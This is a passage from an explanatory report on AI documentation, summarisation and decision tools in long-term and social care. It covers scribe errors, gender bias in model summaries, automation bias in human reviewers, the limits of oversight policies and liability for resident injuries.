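Koeszegi and colleagues at TU Wien in Vienna spent 15 months developing their documentation tool with 24 care workers and 19 residents. They tried it on four staged conversations before moving on to the 40 recordings of real care. The resulting summaries were useful but flawed, and some errors were wrong inferences of the kind described above. The recordings also created tensions between workers and residents that the team had not seen in the earlier design stages.

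*From Generic to Personalized* (Kletter and Koeszegi, 2026) describes how the team then put a version of the tool into one care home for 22 weeks. Workers wore a recorder on their clothing and uploaded the files, and Google's Gemma 3 model used them to write bullet-point reports. Two workers rated 17 of these reports. On average, they scored the quality at 3.8 out of 5 and considered about three-quarters of the content usable.

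The main fault was confusion between speakers. The recorder picked up the worker much more clearly than the resident because it was closer to the worker's mouth. In eight reports examined line by line, an average of 21% of the lines mixed up information about the worker with information about the resident. The researchers gave the model a profile of the worker so that it could recognise and leave out details of the worker's own life, which cut the share to about 11%. But this meant compiling a file on the worker's marital status, relatives, pet and exhaustion, which is a large intrusion on the worker's privacy for the sake of a cleaner note.

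A convincing care note may prove little. In one case, the computer ran out of memory while transcribing, so the model received no transcript. It still wrote a report, with generic statements that there were no complaints, no pain, no changes in mood or behaviour and no unmet needs. The worker rated the report four out of five, judged 90% of it usable and added positive comments. Kletter and Koeszegi attribute this assessment to the absence of obvious errors. If the resident had been in pain that day, the report would still have listed no pain, and the night nurse would have had less reason to ask about it.

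The workers also edited lightly. In half of the 17 reports, they made about 20 changes or fewer per 100 words. One worker judged only 40% of a report usable but changed fewer than 10 words per 100. The researchers suggest automation bias and lack of time as possible reasons. They add that many care workers write German as a second language and may hesitate to alter text that reads better than their own. The study covered only two workers in one home, so it cannot show how common any of this is.

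Metlifecare, a New Zealand company that runs retirement villages and care homes, is introducing an AI scribe called Heidi. In the company's own announcement, a staff member says the tool gives many nurses greater confidence that their notes are "clear, structured, and complete". A nurse can see whether a note is clear and structured by reading it, but must know what was left out to judge whether it is complete. Confidence alone doesn't show that a note is complete, since the Austrian worker was confident about a report based on nothing.

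### How one wrong line can reduce someone's care

The following case is invented, but each step has a counterpart in systems already described. A home care worker visits an 84-year-old woman who can no longer climb her stairs. While helping her dress, the worker mentions that her own hip has healed and she can manage stairs again. The tool attributes the remark to the client and writes "Hip improved. Manages stairs independently." The worker reads the note after her ninth visit of the day, sees a tidy page that is mostly right, and approves it.

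Six months later the client's care is due for review. An assessor who has never met her asks a language model to summarise the notes, and reads in the summary that her mobility has improved. The assessor visits and asks, "Still all right on the stairs?" The client does not want to seem helpless, so she says she is managing. The assessor enters that answer in the questionnaire, and the funding formula assigns her a lower level of funding.

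Her daughter appeals. The official who hears the appeal finds the improvement recorded in the original note, the summary and the assessment, which look like three pieces of evidence. All three come from one remark about somebody else's hip, but nobody can establish that if the organisation has deleted the recording.

The visiting worker had the best chance to stop this error, because she knew whose hip it was. Everyone after her relied on a record that somebody else had approved. The Austrian system has a similar chain on a smaller scale. Its weekly reports combine the daily ones, using the worker's edited version if there is one and the model's output otherwise.

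An omission can be passed on the same way and is harder to trace. If the model leaves out that the woman fell twice in March, the assessor has no false statement to question and prepares for the visit without knowing about the falls.

Social workers' notes reach other decision-makers too. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that AI transcription is harming the integrity of written documents and poses significant risks for family justice. *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, a South Korean study by Joung, Nam and colleagues, points out that social work records help determine who is eligible for support and whose needs the welfare system recognises. The researchers gave four social workers in home care for older people an AI scribe for two weeks. The workers said it brought up information they had missed during interviews. People also forget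 things, so a fair test would compare the tools' notes with those that tired workers write from memory.

### Do summaries describe men and women differently?

A summary can make someone's needs look smaller without saying anything false. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether this happens to women more than to men. Rickman used "pen portraits", in which social workers describe a person's needs at the time of an assessment. They came from a London council's adult social care system and dated from 2010 to 2020.

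Rickman changed only the person's gender in each record, so "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man". Rickman excluded records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and checked by computer that the two versions matched in length, sentence by sentence. That left 617 pairs of records, for people with an average age of 82.5. Because the two people in each pair have identical needs, any consistent difference between a model's summaries of the two versions must come from the model.

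Four models summarised each version at six maximum lengths, which gave 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. Google's T5 and Meta's BART dated from 2019, and Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 from 2024. Rickman compared how positive or negative the summaries sounded according to two automatic measures, how often they used words from themes such as physical health, and how often each individual word appeared.

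Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference in themes or individual words, and only Gemma's were consistently more negative about men on both measures of tone. A negative summary may well help the person it describes, because care services go to people with greater needs. The measures of tone are weak evidence on their own, since their correlation across the summaries was only 0.09, and the word counts are easier to interpret.

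| What Gemma's summaries contained | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Words about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Words about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

Physical health words were only about 5% more common for men, so most pairs probably gave a similar overall picture, but individual pairs could differ a great deal. One summary described an 84-year-old man who lived alone and had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same record had a woman's name, the summary described her as independent and able to maintain her personal care despite her limitations. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

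Rickman also searched the 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms to see whether the models had invented diagnoses, and found only 18 cases. The differences in Gemma's output therefore came mainly from leaving out women's problems or describing them vaguely. The search would not have found other kinds of invention, such as a false claim that someone can wash without help.

The study did not test whether social workers who read these summaries would give women less care. An assessor's visit may correct the impression a summary gives, though Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect that to remove the whole effect. The records were 200 to 500 words long and came from one council.

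The models Rickman tested are now old. Google said in response to the study that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. By July 2026, *Large Language Models in Post-Acute and Long-Term Care* (2026), a letter in the journal JAMDA, listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the leading models. Such models can process about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, enough for a very long case file. Rickman's hardware could not handle records of more than 500 words. The Austrian care home used the third-generation Gemma, but the researchers there did not test it for gender differences. Rickman's figures therefore can't be used to estimate bias in a tool that a council buys today.

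Gemma and Llama 3 came out in the same year and were of similar size, and a buyer could not have guessed from their descriptions which one would treat women's records differently. An earlier review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reported gender bias in 15 of the 16 studies that had looked for it, so suppliers should have to demonstrate a clean result like Llama 3's. Councils may not know which model to ask about. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, from Rickman's own university, notes that it is unclear which models councils use.

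### Transcription tools in UK social work

The fullest evidence on how UK social workers use these tools comes from *Scribe and Prejudice?*, a February 2026 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the effects of AI and data on society. For the report, part of the institute's *Transcribing trust* project, researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that gives legal advice on social care. By then, 85 local authorities were using the tools in social care, according to an institute figure cited by CARE (2026), a campaign group.

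Many of the workers liked the tools. They said they spent less time on paperwork, paid more attention to the person in front of them and had a better balance between work and home, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*. These gains are worthwhile in a job where typing can take up much of the day, but the interviews did not measure them.

In *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, observers timed staff in 14 German long-term care facilities before and after they started using a speech assistant. Average documentation time fell from about 54 minutes to 39. Staff spent less time writing, but slightly more time reviewing entries and looking for information. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in the facilities may account for part of the saving.

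The institute also heard about serious errors. CARE says official records have included false warnings of suicidal thoughts. Such a warning could lead to an unnecessary crisis visit and be carried into later assessments. Interviews can show that these errors occur, but not how often. Councils are not well placed to measure the rate either. The institute called their approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, and found that they mostly evaluated efficiency and paid little attention to the effects on people receiving care.

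Some people may say less when a device is recording them, and even an accurate transcript will then be a poor account of their needs. Workers told the institute that recording could be a problem for people with certain health conditions or bad memories of police interviews, according to *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* (2026) by BASW, the professional association for UK social workers.

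The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that the workers "assume full responsibility for AI transcription tools". But they disagreed about how reliable the tools were and what having a "human in the loop" required of them. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, reports that some spent minutes checking a document and others spent hours. Both groups approved their documents in the same way, so a later reader could not tell how carefully a document had been checked.

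Their employers had given them little training or guidance for making that choice. The institute asked regulators, councils and professional bodies for guidance with "clear accountability structures", and for research into how much checking is enough. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) followed in November.

### What can the person who signs check?

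Whoever signs a note is usually responsible for its contents. This is plainly right for a handwritten note, because the worker chose every word. There is also a good argument for keeping the rule when a model writes the draft. The worker, unlike the developer, was at the visit, and would have less reason to read the draft carefully if they could blame the software for mistakes.

How fair the rule is depends on how much time the worker has. Suppose a visit lasts 45 minutes and the two people speak about 130 words a minute between them. The transcript will have about 5,850 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute takes 23 minutes, and the worker still has to compare it with the note. If the tool saved 25 minutes of writing, a full check would use up almost all of that time. Reading only the finished note might take three minutes, which would leave enough of the time saved to make the tool worth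 buying.

A three-minute check relies on the worker's memory, so it works best soon after the visit and much less well at the end of a day with nine visits. If a home responds to a 15-minute saving by giving each worker 15 minutes more of other tasks, it also takes away the time meant for checking. BASW has warned that social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies, but an employer that fills the saved time this way makes it hard for them to carry out their duty to check.

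Summaries of long files raise a different problem, because the person who signs one may never have seen the source notes. A file of 500 notes of 150 words each has 75,000 words and would take five hours to read. Nobody will do that to check a one-page summary, because it would take the time the summary was meant to save.

| Fault in the text | Worker who made the visit | Worker who has not read the file |
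|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Will probably notice if they remember the visit well | May notice if it conflicts with what the client says or does |
| Remark credited to the wrong person | Will probably notice | Has little chance of noticing |
| Missing fact | May notice, unless they have forgotten it too | Has almost no chance of noticing |
| Vague or softened wording | May accept it, because each phrase is roughly true | Has almost no chance of noticing |

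Without a summary, many workers would not read the file. Rickman notes that care records often span decades and that people have come to avoidable harm because workers did not know about important details in them. Even an imperfect summary could prevent some of that harm. For this reason, the Austrian project described in ITEC's *AutoGeri-Assist kicks off collaboration with DOKH Friesach* (2026) aims to summarise the long histories of older hospital patients. Its clinical work began only in October 2026, and it has no results yet. The project says its system will not replace "the expertise and responsibility of medical staff". Staff would therefore remain responsible, as is usual, even though they will use the summary because they lack the time to read the history.

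Before cutting the woman's care hours, the assessor could still open the note behind the claim that her mobility had improved, and ask her to show how she gets upstairs. It is fair to hold the assessor responsible for checking the few facts on which a decision depends, but not for a fall that the summary left out, unless something else should have alerted her to it. The organisation that chose the summariser could have compared a sample of its summaries with the full files, and it bears more responsibility if it never did.

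A social worker who signs a summary cannot detect the pattern Rickman found, however carefully she reads, because she sees what the model wrote about Mrs Smith but not what it would have written about Mr Smith. "Despite her limitations, she is independent" may seem kind when read alone. The developer can compare the two versions, and so can a council, since Rickman has published the code for the test and councils hold the records to run it on.

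## Whether a human reviewer catches the system's mistakes

Organisations that use AI in care usually rely on the trained worker who signs a summary or reads a risk score to notice and correct the system's mistakes. Most policies on automated decisions also assume that a human reviewer will do this. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents from around the world and found that they rarely cited evidence that such oversight works.

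Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the European Union's data protection law does, but an agency can get around such a restriction by having someone click "approve". Fourteen others require that a person keep discretion over the decision. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement but do not define it precisely.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can reliably correct a system only under several conditions:

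- **Independent information.** The reviewer knows something the system did not use, for example because they have watched the resident try to stand. Someone who sees only the score has nothing to compare it with.
- **Skill.** They could make a sound judgement without the system.
- **Time.** They can look at the resident or the records before they have to answer.
- **Authority.** They can replace the output. Australian assessors cannot change a client's funding level, whatever they think of it, while naviHealth's medical directors can overrule a prediction on paper.
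- **No penalty for disagreeing.** Former Brookdale managers said that scheduling more staff than the software advised could cost them part of their bonus.

A reviewer needs time, knowledge of the resident, and the authority to act, and none of these makes up for the lack of another. A nurse with an hour to spare will not catch a wrong score for a resident she has never met, and an assessor who knows what is wrong cannot correct it without the authority to change the score.

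Experiments mostly test how information, skill and time affect whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. Participants can disagree with the AI without a manager punishing them for it, so they are freer to disagree than many care workers are.

### How nurses and doctors respond to wrong advice

Almost all of these experiments come from hospital medicine. The nearest evidence from long-term care is a single case, the Austrian care worker who praised a report that the software had written without any transcript. In interviews for *AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Long-Term Care*, some participants expected AI to be especially useful to inexperienced caregivers, but the interviews did not measure whether it was.

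Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes one of the largest experiments, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI prediction of an emergency, AI annotations pointing to relevant data, both, or neither.

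AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that when the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A drop of more than 100% means that they worried more about the stable patients than about those in danger. Some of the cases the AI got wrong were easy for nurses working without it, so the participants had the information and skill to catch those mistakes but followed the predictions anyway.

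People sometimes accept advice they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short invented cases each. The AI's recommendation was wrong in 11 of the 21. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less on average, but they still accepted 374 of 748, or 50%. They also rejected 16% of the correct ones, counting answers not given in time as rejections. They learned after every case whether the AI had been right, so they had ample evidence that it was unreliable.

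The task closest to care-home work was judging photographs of chronic wounds. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians whether moisture had damaged the skin at the wound's edge. Half of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and the researchers had not warned participants of possible errors. Nurses agreed with 39% of the wrong recommendations on average. The rate was 29% among people with certified training in wound care and 46% among those without it. The researchers concluded that non-specialists, who could gain most from such a system, are also the most likely to follow it when it is wrong. This makes it look riskier to rely on AI to help inexperienced caregivers.

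Nine in ten of those participants worked in inpatient settings. A nurse in a care home could also touch and smell the wound and might remember how it looked last week. This may help her do better than the participants, but she may do worse if she has no wound specialist to ask.

Some of the same researchers later studied 223 physicians and nurses in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026). Correct AI advice multiplied the participants' odds of a correct decision by ten, while incorrect advice lowered their accuracy. Introducing the AI had no clear effect overall, which shows how the gains and losses can cancel out.

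Training physicians to use AI may not be enough to ensure that they catch its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those given error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

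AI can also improve people's work considerably. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. An AI that is rarely wrong has few chances to mislead anyone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists became less accurate in only 32 observations after seeing the AI's prediction.

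### Do explanations help?

Seeing the system's reasons may not help a reviewer spot the bad ones, though designers often hope it will. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in an early test in 2023 that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not prevent this. In the Ohio State experiment, annotations had very little influence once participants could see the prediction.

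Newer systems cite sources for their answers, which looks like a better kind of explanation because the reader can check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested one such system on 46 physicians. Each physician answered 16 questions about skin conditions, then saw the AI's answers with citations and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

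Physicians were more likely to accept the AI's answer when they thought a citation supported it, whether or not the answer was right. When they had answered wrongly and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 77% of cases with apparent support and 34% without it. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in only eight of 23 cases with apparent support, compared with 92% of cases without it. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so part of the difference may come from the questions.

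Expertise may help people resist a convincing explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. In long-term care, aides do most of the hands-on work and may have little clinical training, so a written reason for a low fall-risk score is useful to them mainly if it includes something they can check, such as "no falls in the last year".

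### Automation bias, alert fatigue and loss of skill

Reviewers miss errors for different reasons, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because no warning appeared. In the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times and corrected a wrong one 29 times. Changes from correct to wrong were equally common with and without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

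One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. Another is to tell reviewers how far to trust each output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians reviewed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating for each case, produced by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. This remedy depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

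Alert fatigue, also called alarm fatigue, is the opposite problem to automation bias because it makes people less responsive to a system's alerts. A carer worn down by false fall alarms needs fewer of them, or a colleague who can share them. A warning that AI can be wrong would suit someone with automation bias, but it could make this carer slower to answer the next alarm. According to *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI in nursing, technically accurate tools brought no benefit when they disrupted nurses' work or contributed to alert fatigue. Schellmann (2026) writes in *AI enters the exam room* that when alerts misfire, "nurses still carry the risk".

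A person who relies on a system for years may become worse at the task and therefore worse at judging the system. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, covered 5,013 procedures by 13 doctors and found no significant loss of skill.

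If the effect is real, the remedy is regular practice without the system. Staff turnover creates a related problem in long-term care, because new workers may never learn the skill. An assessor who has never worked out how many hours of help a client needs will find it hard to tell that 32 is too few.

### When does review reduce the number of errors?

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer checks all of them, catches some of the 50 errors and mistakenly changes some of the 950 correct outputs. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs, then

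errors after review = 50 × (1 − c) + 950 × f.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors missed | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Approves nearly everything | 10% | 0% | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Careful | 60% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Equally alert, but changes more | 60% | 4% | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| As in Chanda and colleagues | 34% | 10% | 33 | 99 | 132 |
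| As in Choudhury and colleagues | 50% | 16% | 25 | 156 | 181 |

Review reduces the total number of errors only if *f*, the share of correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong, is less than *c*/19, where *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches. The divisor is 19 because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. If a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, review adds more errors than it removes once the reviewer spoils more than about 3% of the correct outputs.

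The last two rows use real rates, and their results look bad because this imaginary system is right much more often than the AI in either experiment. Clinicians with those rates would reduce errors only if the system were wrong at least about a quarter of the time. In Choudhury's experiment, the AI was wrong 52% of the time, and review reduced the errors from 748 wrong recommendations to 486 wrong decisions. The clinicians accepted 374 wrong recommendations and rejected 112 correct ones. This count favors the clinicians, since rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't mean they knew the right one.

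The physicians in Chanda's study had the opposite result. The published counts imply that the AI was right in about 87.5% of their decisions. Its help raised the physicians' accuracy to 82.6%, but they would have done better by accepting every answer. With a system that is right 95% of the time, people might overrule fewer correct answers but probably also catch fewer errors.

A good reviewer can still add errors if their disagreements have nothing to do with where the system goes wrong. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, gives a formula for this case:

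team error = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p),

where *R* is how often the reviewer follows the system, *A* is the system's accuracy and *p* is the reviewer's own accuracy. If *R* is 80%, *A* is 95% and *p* is 90%, the team is wrong 6% of the time, compared with 5% for the system alone. Independent information is so valuable because it helps the reviewer disagree in the right places.

Reviewing fewer cases can also help. Suppose the organisation sends the reviewer only 100 outputs that conflict with something else in the record, such as a low fall-risk score for a woman who fell last week, and that these include 30 of the 50 errors. The reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 4% of correct outputs would miss 12 of those 30 and create about three new errors. Adding the 20 errors that nobody reviewed leaves 35 in total. The same person reviewing all 1,000 outputs would leave 58 errors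 and have a tenth as much time for each output. However, this check would miss a fault that doesn't make any one person's record look odd, such as the missing diabetes codes in Arkansas.

These totals count all errors equally, which is often wrong in care. If each of the 50 original errors leaves someone without needed help, and each of the 38 new ones gives someone slightly more help than they need, an agency may reasonably prefer 58 errors to 50.

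An organisation can measure how well its own reviewers catch the system's mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining the changes in both directions. The organisation also has to establish which answer was right, for example by having experts reassess a sample of residents, because it cannot tell from a count of overrides alone whether they were correct.

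### When overrides make decisions worse or less equal

Evidence from American courts suggests that giving people discretion to override a system can cause serious harm. Judges in many places see a score that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and they are free to ignore it. Green cites studies from several jurisdictions showing that judges often overrode recommendations to release people, which led to more detention. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so introducing the scores widened racial disparities in detention.

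Overrides in care could be unequal too. An assessor may be more willing to raise the hours of a client whose daughter argues well than those of a client who lives alone and says she is managing. Over hundreds of decisions, help would shift towards people with confident relatives, even if nobody intended it and each override seemed kind and had a plausible reason.

But the courts are an imperfect guide to care. A judge may face public anger for releasing someone who then commits a crime, while few people will notice a wrongful detention. A care assessor meets the person who will go without help, and may have a manager who worries about the budget. These pressures could push assessors to override the system toward either more care or less. Green also mentions more favourable evidence from a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania, where staff were able to override many of an algorithm's mistakes.

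In Idaho and Australia, reviewers changed most of the results they reconsidered. That does not show that the new results were better, or that clients of different races or with different family support got the same treatment.

The demand for discretion is still reasonable because no questionnaire covers everything that affects a person's need for care. An override is easiest to justify when the reviewer can name a fact the system did not have, such as the death last month of a husband who did all the cooking. It is harder to justify when the reviewer only feels that the number is too low, because the experiments give little reason to trust that feeling. An agency can allow both kinds of override and ask for a short reason, then check every few months whether some groups of clients receive far more overrides than others with similar needs. But if giving a reason takes half an hour, staff will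 stop overriding even when they are right.

### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Green argues that oversight policies can do harm even when everybody means well. Since people cannot reliably correct algorithms, a promise that a human will make the final decision gives lawmakers and the public a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt a tool it would not trust to work alone. If the tool injures someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the worker who approved the output.

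One of Green's examples is Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits. In another, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could use risk scores in sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, and it must then be good enough to do so.

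Green concludes from this that an agency should fix or abandon an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. Before using any algorithm, the agency should publish a written justification, including evidence that any planned human oversight works, and the public should have a chance to review and approve it. Green calls this approach institutional oversight.

The best reply is that removing individual review does not make agencies more careful. Arkansas and Australia both forbade their assessors to change the result, and neither had tested its system properly before using it on people. Institutional oversight is also slow. Australia expects to publish its independent review of the algorithms more than a year after they began setting people's funding, but a client who cannot get out of bed needs someone with the power to act this week. Poor review is not inevitable, either. Much of the evidence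 Green cites concerns people who received little help in judging the output, and the recent trial with traffic-light ratings suggests that better design can improve reviewers' performance.

Green thinks training and design will probably help but doubts they can solve the whole problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because they think it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. This objection is convincing for a score that combines thousands of past records, which a nurse can't reproduce, but weaker when the error is a wrong fact about a resident she looked after that morning.

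The two positions are compatible in practice, since Green would allow human review where evidence shows it works. An agency can let staff override results now but not count their review as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors they catch. Green's point about blame applies even when review works well. The careful reviewer in the calculation misses 20 of the 50 errors, leaving 20 people with wrong results that a professional has approved.

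## Who pays when a resident is injured

Even the careful reviewer in the last calculation missed 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. When such an error injures a resident, whether anyone has to pay under personal injury law depends heavily on what the resident can prove.

In an invented case, an 84-year-old man with dementia lives in a care home with radar sensors in the bedrooms. At eleven one night he gets up, falls and breaks his hip. The software misclassifies his stillness as sleep and sends no alert. Carers used to check every resident at midnight, two and four, but the home cut this to one check at five when it installed the sensors, so a carer doesn't find him until then. After six hours on the floor he also has a pressure sore and kidney damage, and he never walks again.

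### What the missed alarm caused

The man had already broken his hip when the sensor failed, so a claim about the missing alert can cover only the harm from lying on the floor, which includes the pain, the pressure sore, the kidney damage and perhaps a worse recovery. His lawyer would need a doctor to separate that harm from what the fracture alone would have caused. This is easy for the sore but hard for any lost ability to walk, because many people his age never walk well again after a broken hip, however quickly help comes. If the system should also have given a bed-exit warning, the missing warning could be a cause of the fracture too.

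The long wait had two causes. A carer might have come within ten minutes if the alert had worked, and someone would have found the resident at midnight if the home had kept its old rounds. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Most of this harm would have been avoided if either the developer had not made its error or the home had not changed its rounds, so neither can avoid liability by blaming the other.

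### Claims against the carer, the home and the developer

To win a negligence claim, the man must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and harmed him as a result. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) notes that medical malpractice law follows this pattern in both the United States and Germany, and that the patient generally has to prove the case. In an American trial, each side hires experts and lay jurors choose between them. A German court appoints an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

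The claim against the carer is weak because she made the only check on her schedule and received no alert. It would be stronger if the log showed an alert that she had not answered. Either way, she probably could not afford to pay. An employer is normally liable for its workers' carelessness on the job, so the man's lawyer will sue the home and may not name her, though she could still lose her job.

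The home is easier to sue because it made decisions of its own. It cut the night checks and, let us suppose, never compared the sensors' alerts with the falls its carers found. Ordinary documents can prove this, such as the old and new schedules, emails about the change and the alert log. The home will reply that it bought a reputable system and used it as other homes do. That helps but may not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few owners supplied them at the time. A court could similarly decide that every home that cut its rounds because of an untested alarm was careless. By the same reasoning, it might one day find a home careless for having no alarms.

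Negligence is harder to prove against the developer. The man must show that the company should have known its software confused lying still on the floor with sleeping, and the company holds the test results that would show this. It may call them trade secrets, as Idaho did with its budget formula. In a product liability claim, he can often win by proving that the product was defective, without proving carelessness. American courts have long disagreed about whether software alone is a product. The question is easier when the software comes with a ceiling-mounted sensor.

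Cost may stop the man before any of these problems arises. Suppose the extra harm is worth $100,000, he has a 40% chance of winning, and his lawyer would take a third of the award. The lawyer's expected fee is

0.4 × $100,000 × 1/3 ≈ $13,300,

which may not pay for the lawyer's time, let alone for a doctor and a software expert. The man has no wages to lose and few years of future costs to claim, so his injury is worth less in court than the same injury to a worker of 40. Many sound claims probably never begin.

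### Federal duties and corporate negligence in the United States

Nursing homes that take Medicare patients must give care that meets "professional standards of practice" (Duncan, *Artificial Intelligence and the Standard of Care*, 2024). The federal rules also require enough supervision to prevent accidents. An inspector can cite and fine a home that breaks them, but the fine does not go to the resident. For an injured resident, the rules are mainly useful as evidence of how a reasonable home behaves. A resident of an assisted-living home like Brookdale's must look to state law for that evidence.

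Duncan, a lawyer who represents care providers, advises homes to ask whether a tool meets the professional standard for a particular resident and purpose. A court would usually need an expert to answer that, and the answer can change. Duncan gives the example of opioids, which medical bodies once endorsed for chronic pain and doctors later prescribed much more cautiously.

Sometimes a home risks a claim whether it follows the software or ignores it. Duncan cites a sepsis detector that produced thousands of false alerts. Sepsis can kill quickly, so ignoring an alert is dangerous, but an unnecessary trip to hospital can distress a frail resident and expose them to infection.

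In some states, the man could also sue the home for corporate negligence, meaning its own failings as a company. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court recognised this claim against hospitals in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), listing duties that include maintaining safe equipment and adopting adequate policies. In *Scampone v. Highland Park Care Center* (2012), a case about chronic understaffing, the same court refused to exempt nursing homes and the companies that manage them. The doctrine suits the man's case because the carer followed her instructions and the instructions were at fault. Not every state recognises corporate negligence by that name, but residents can often challenge the same management decisions through an ordinary negligence claim.

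### Software that the FDA does not review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
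- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption, saying it would not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

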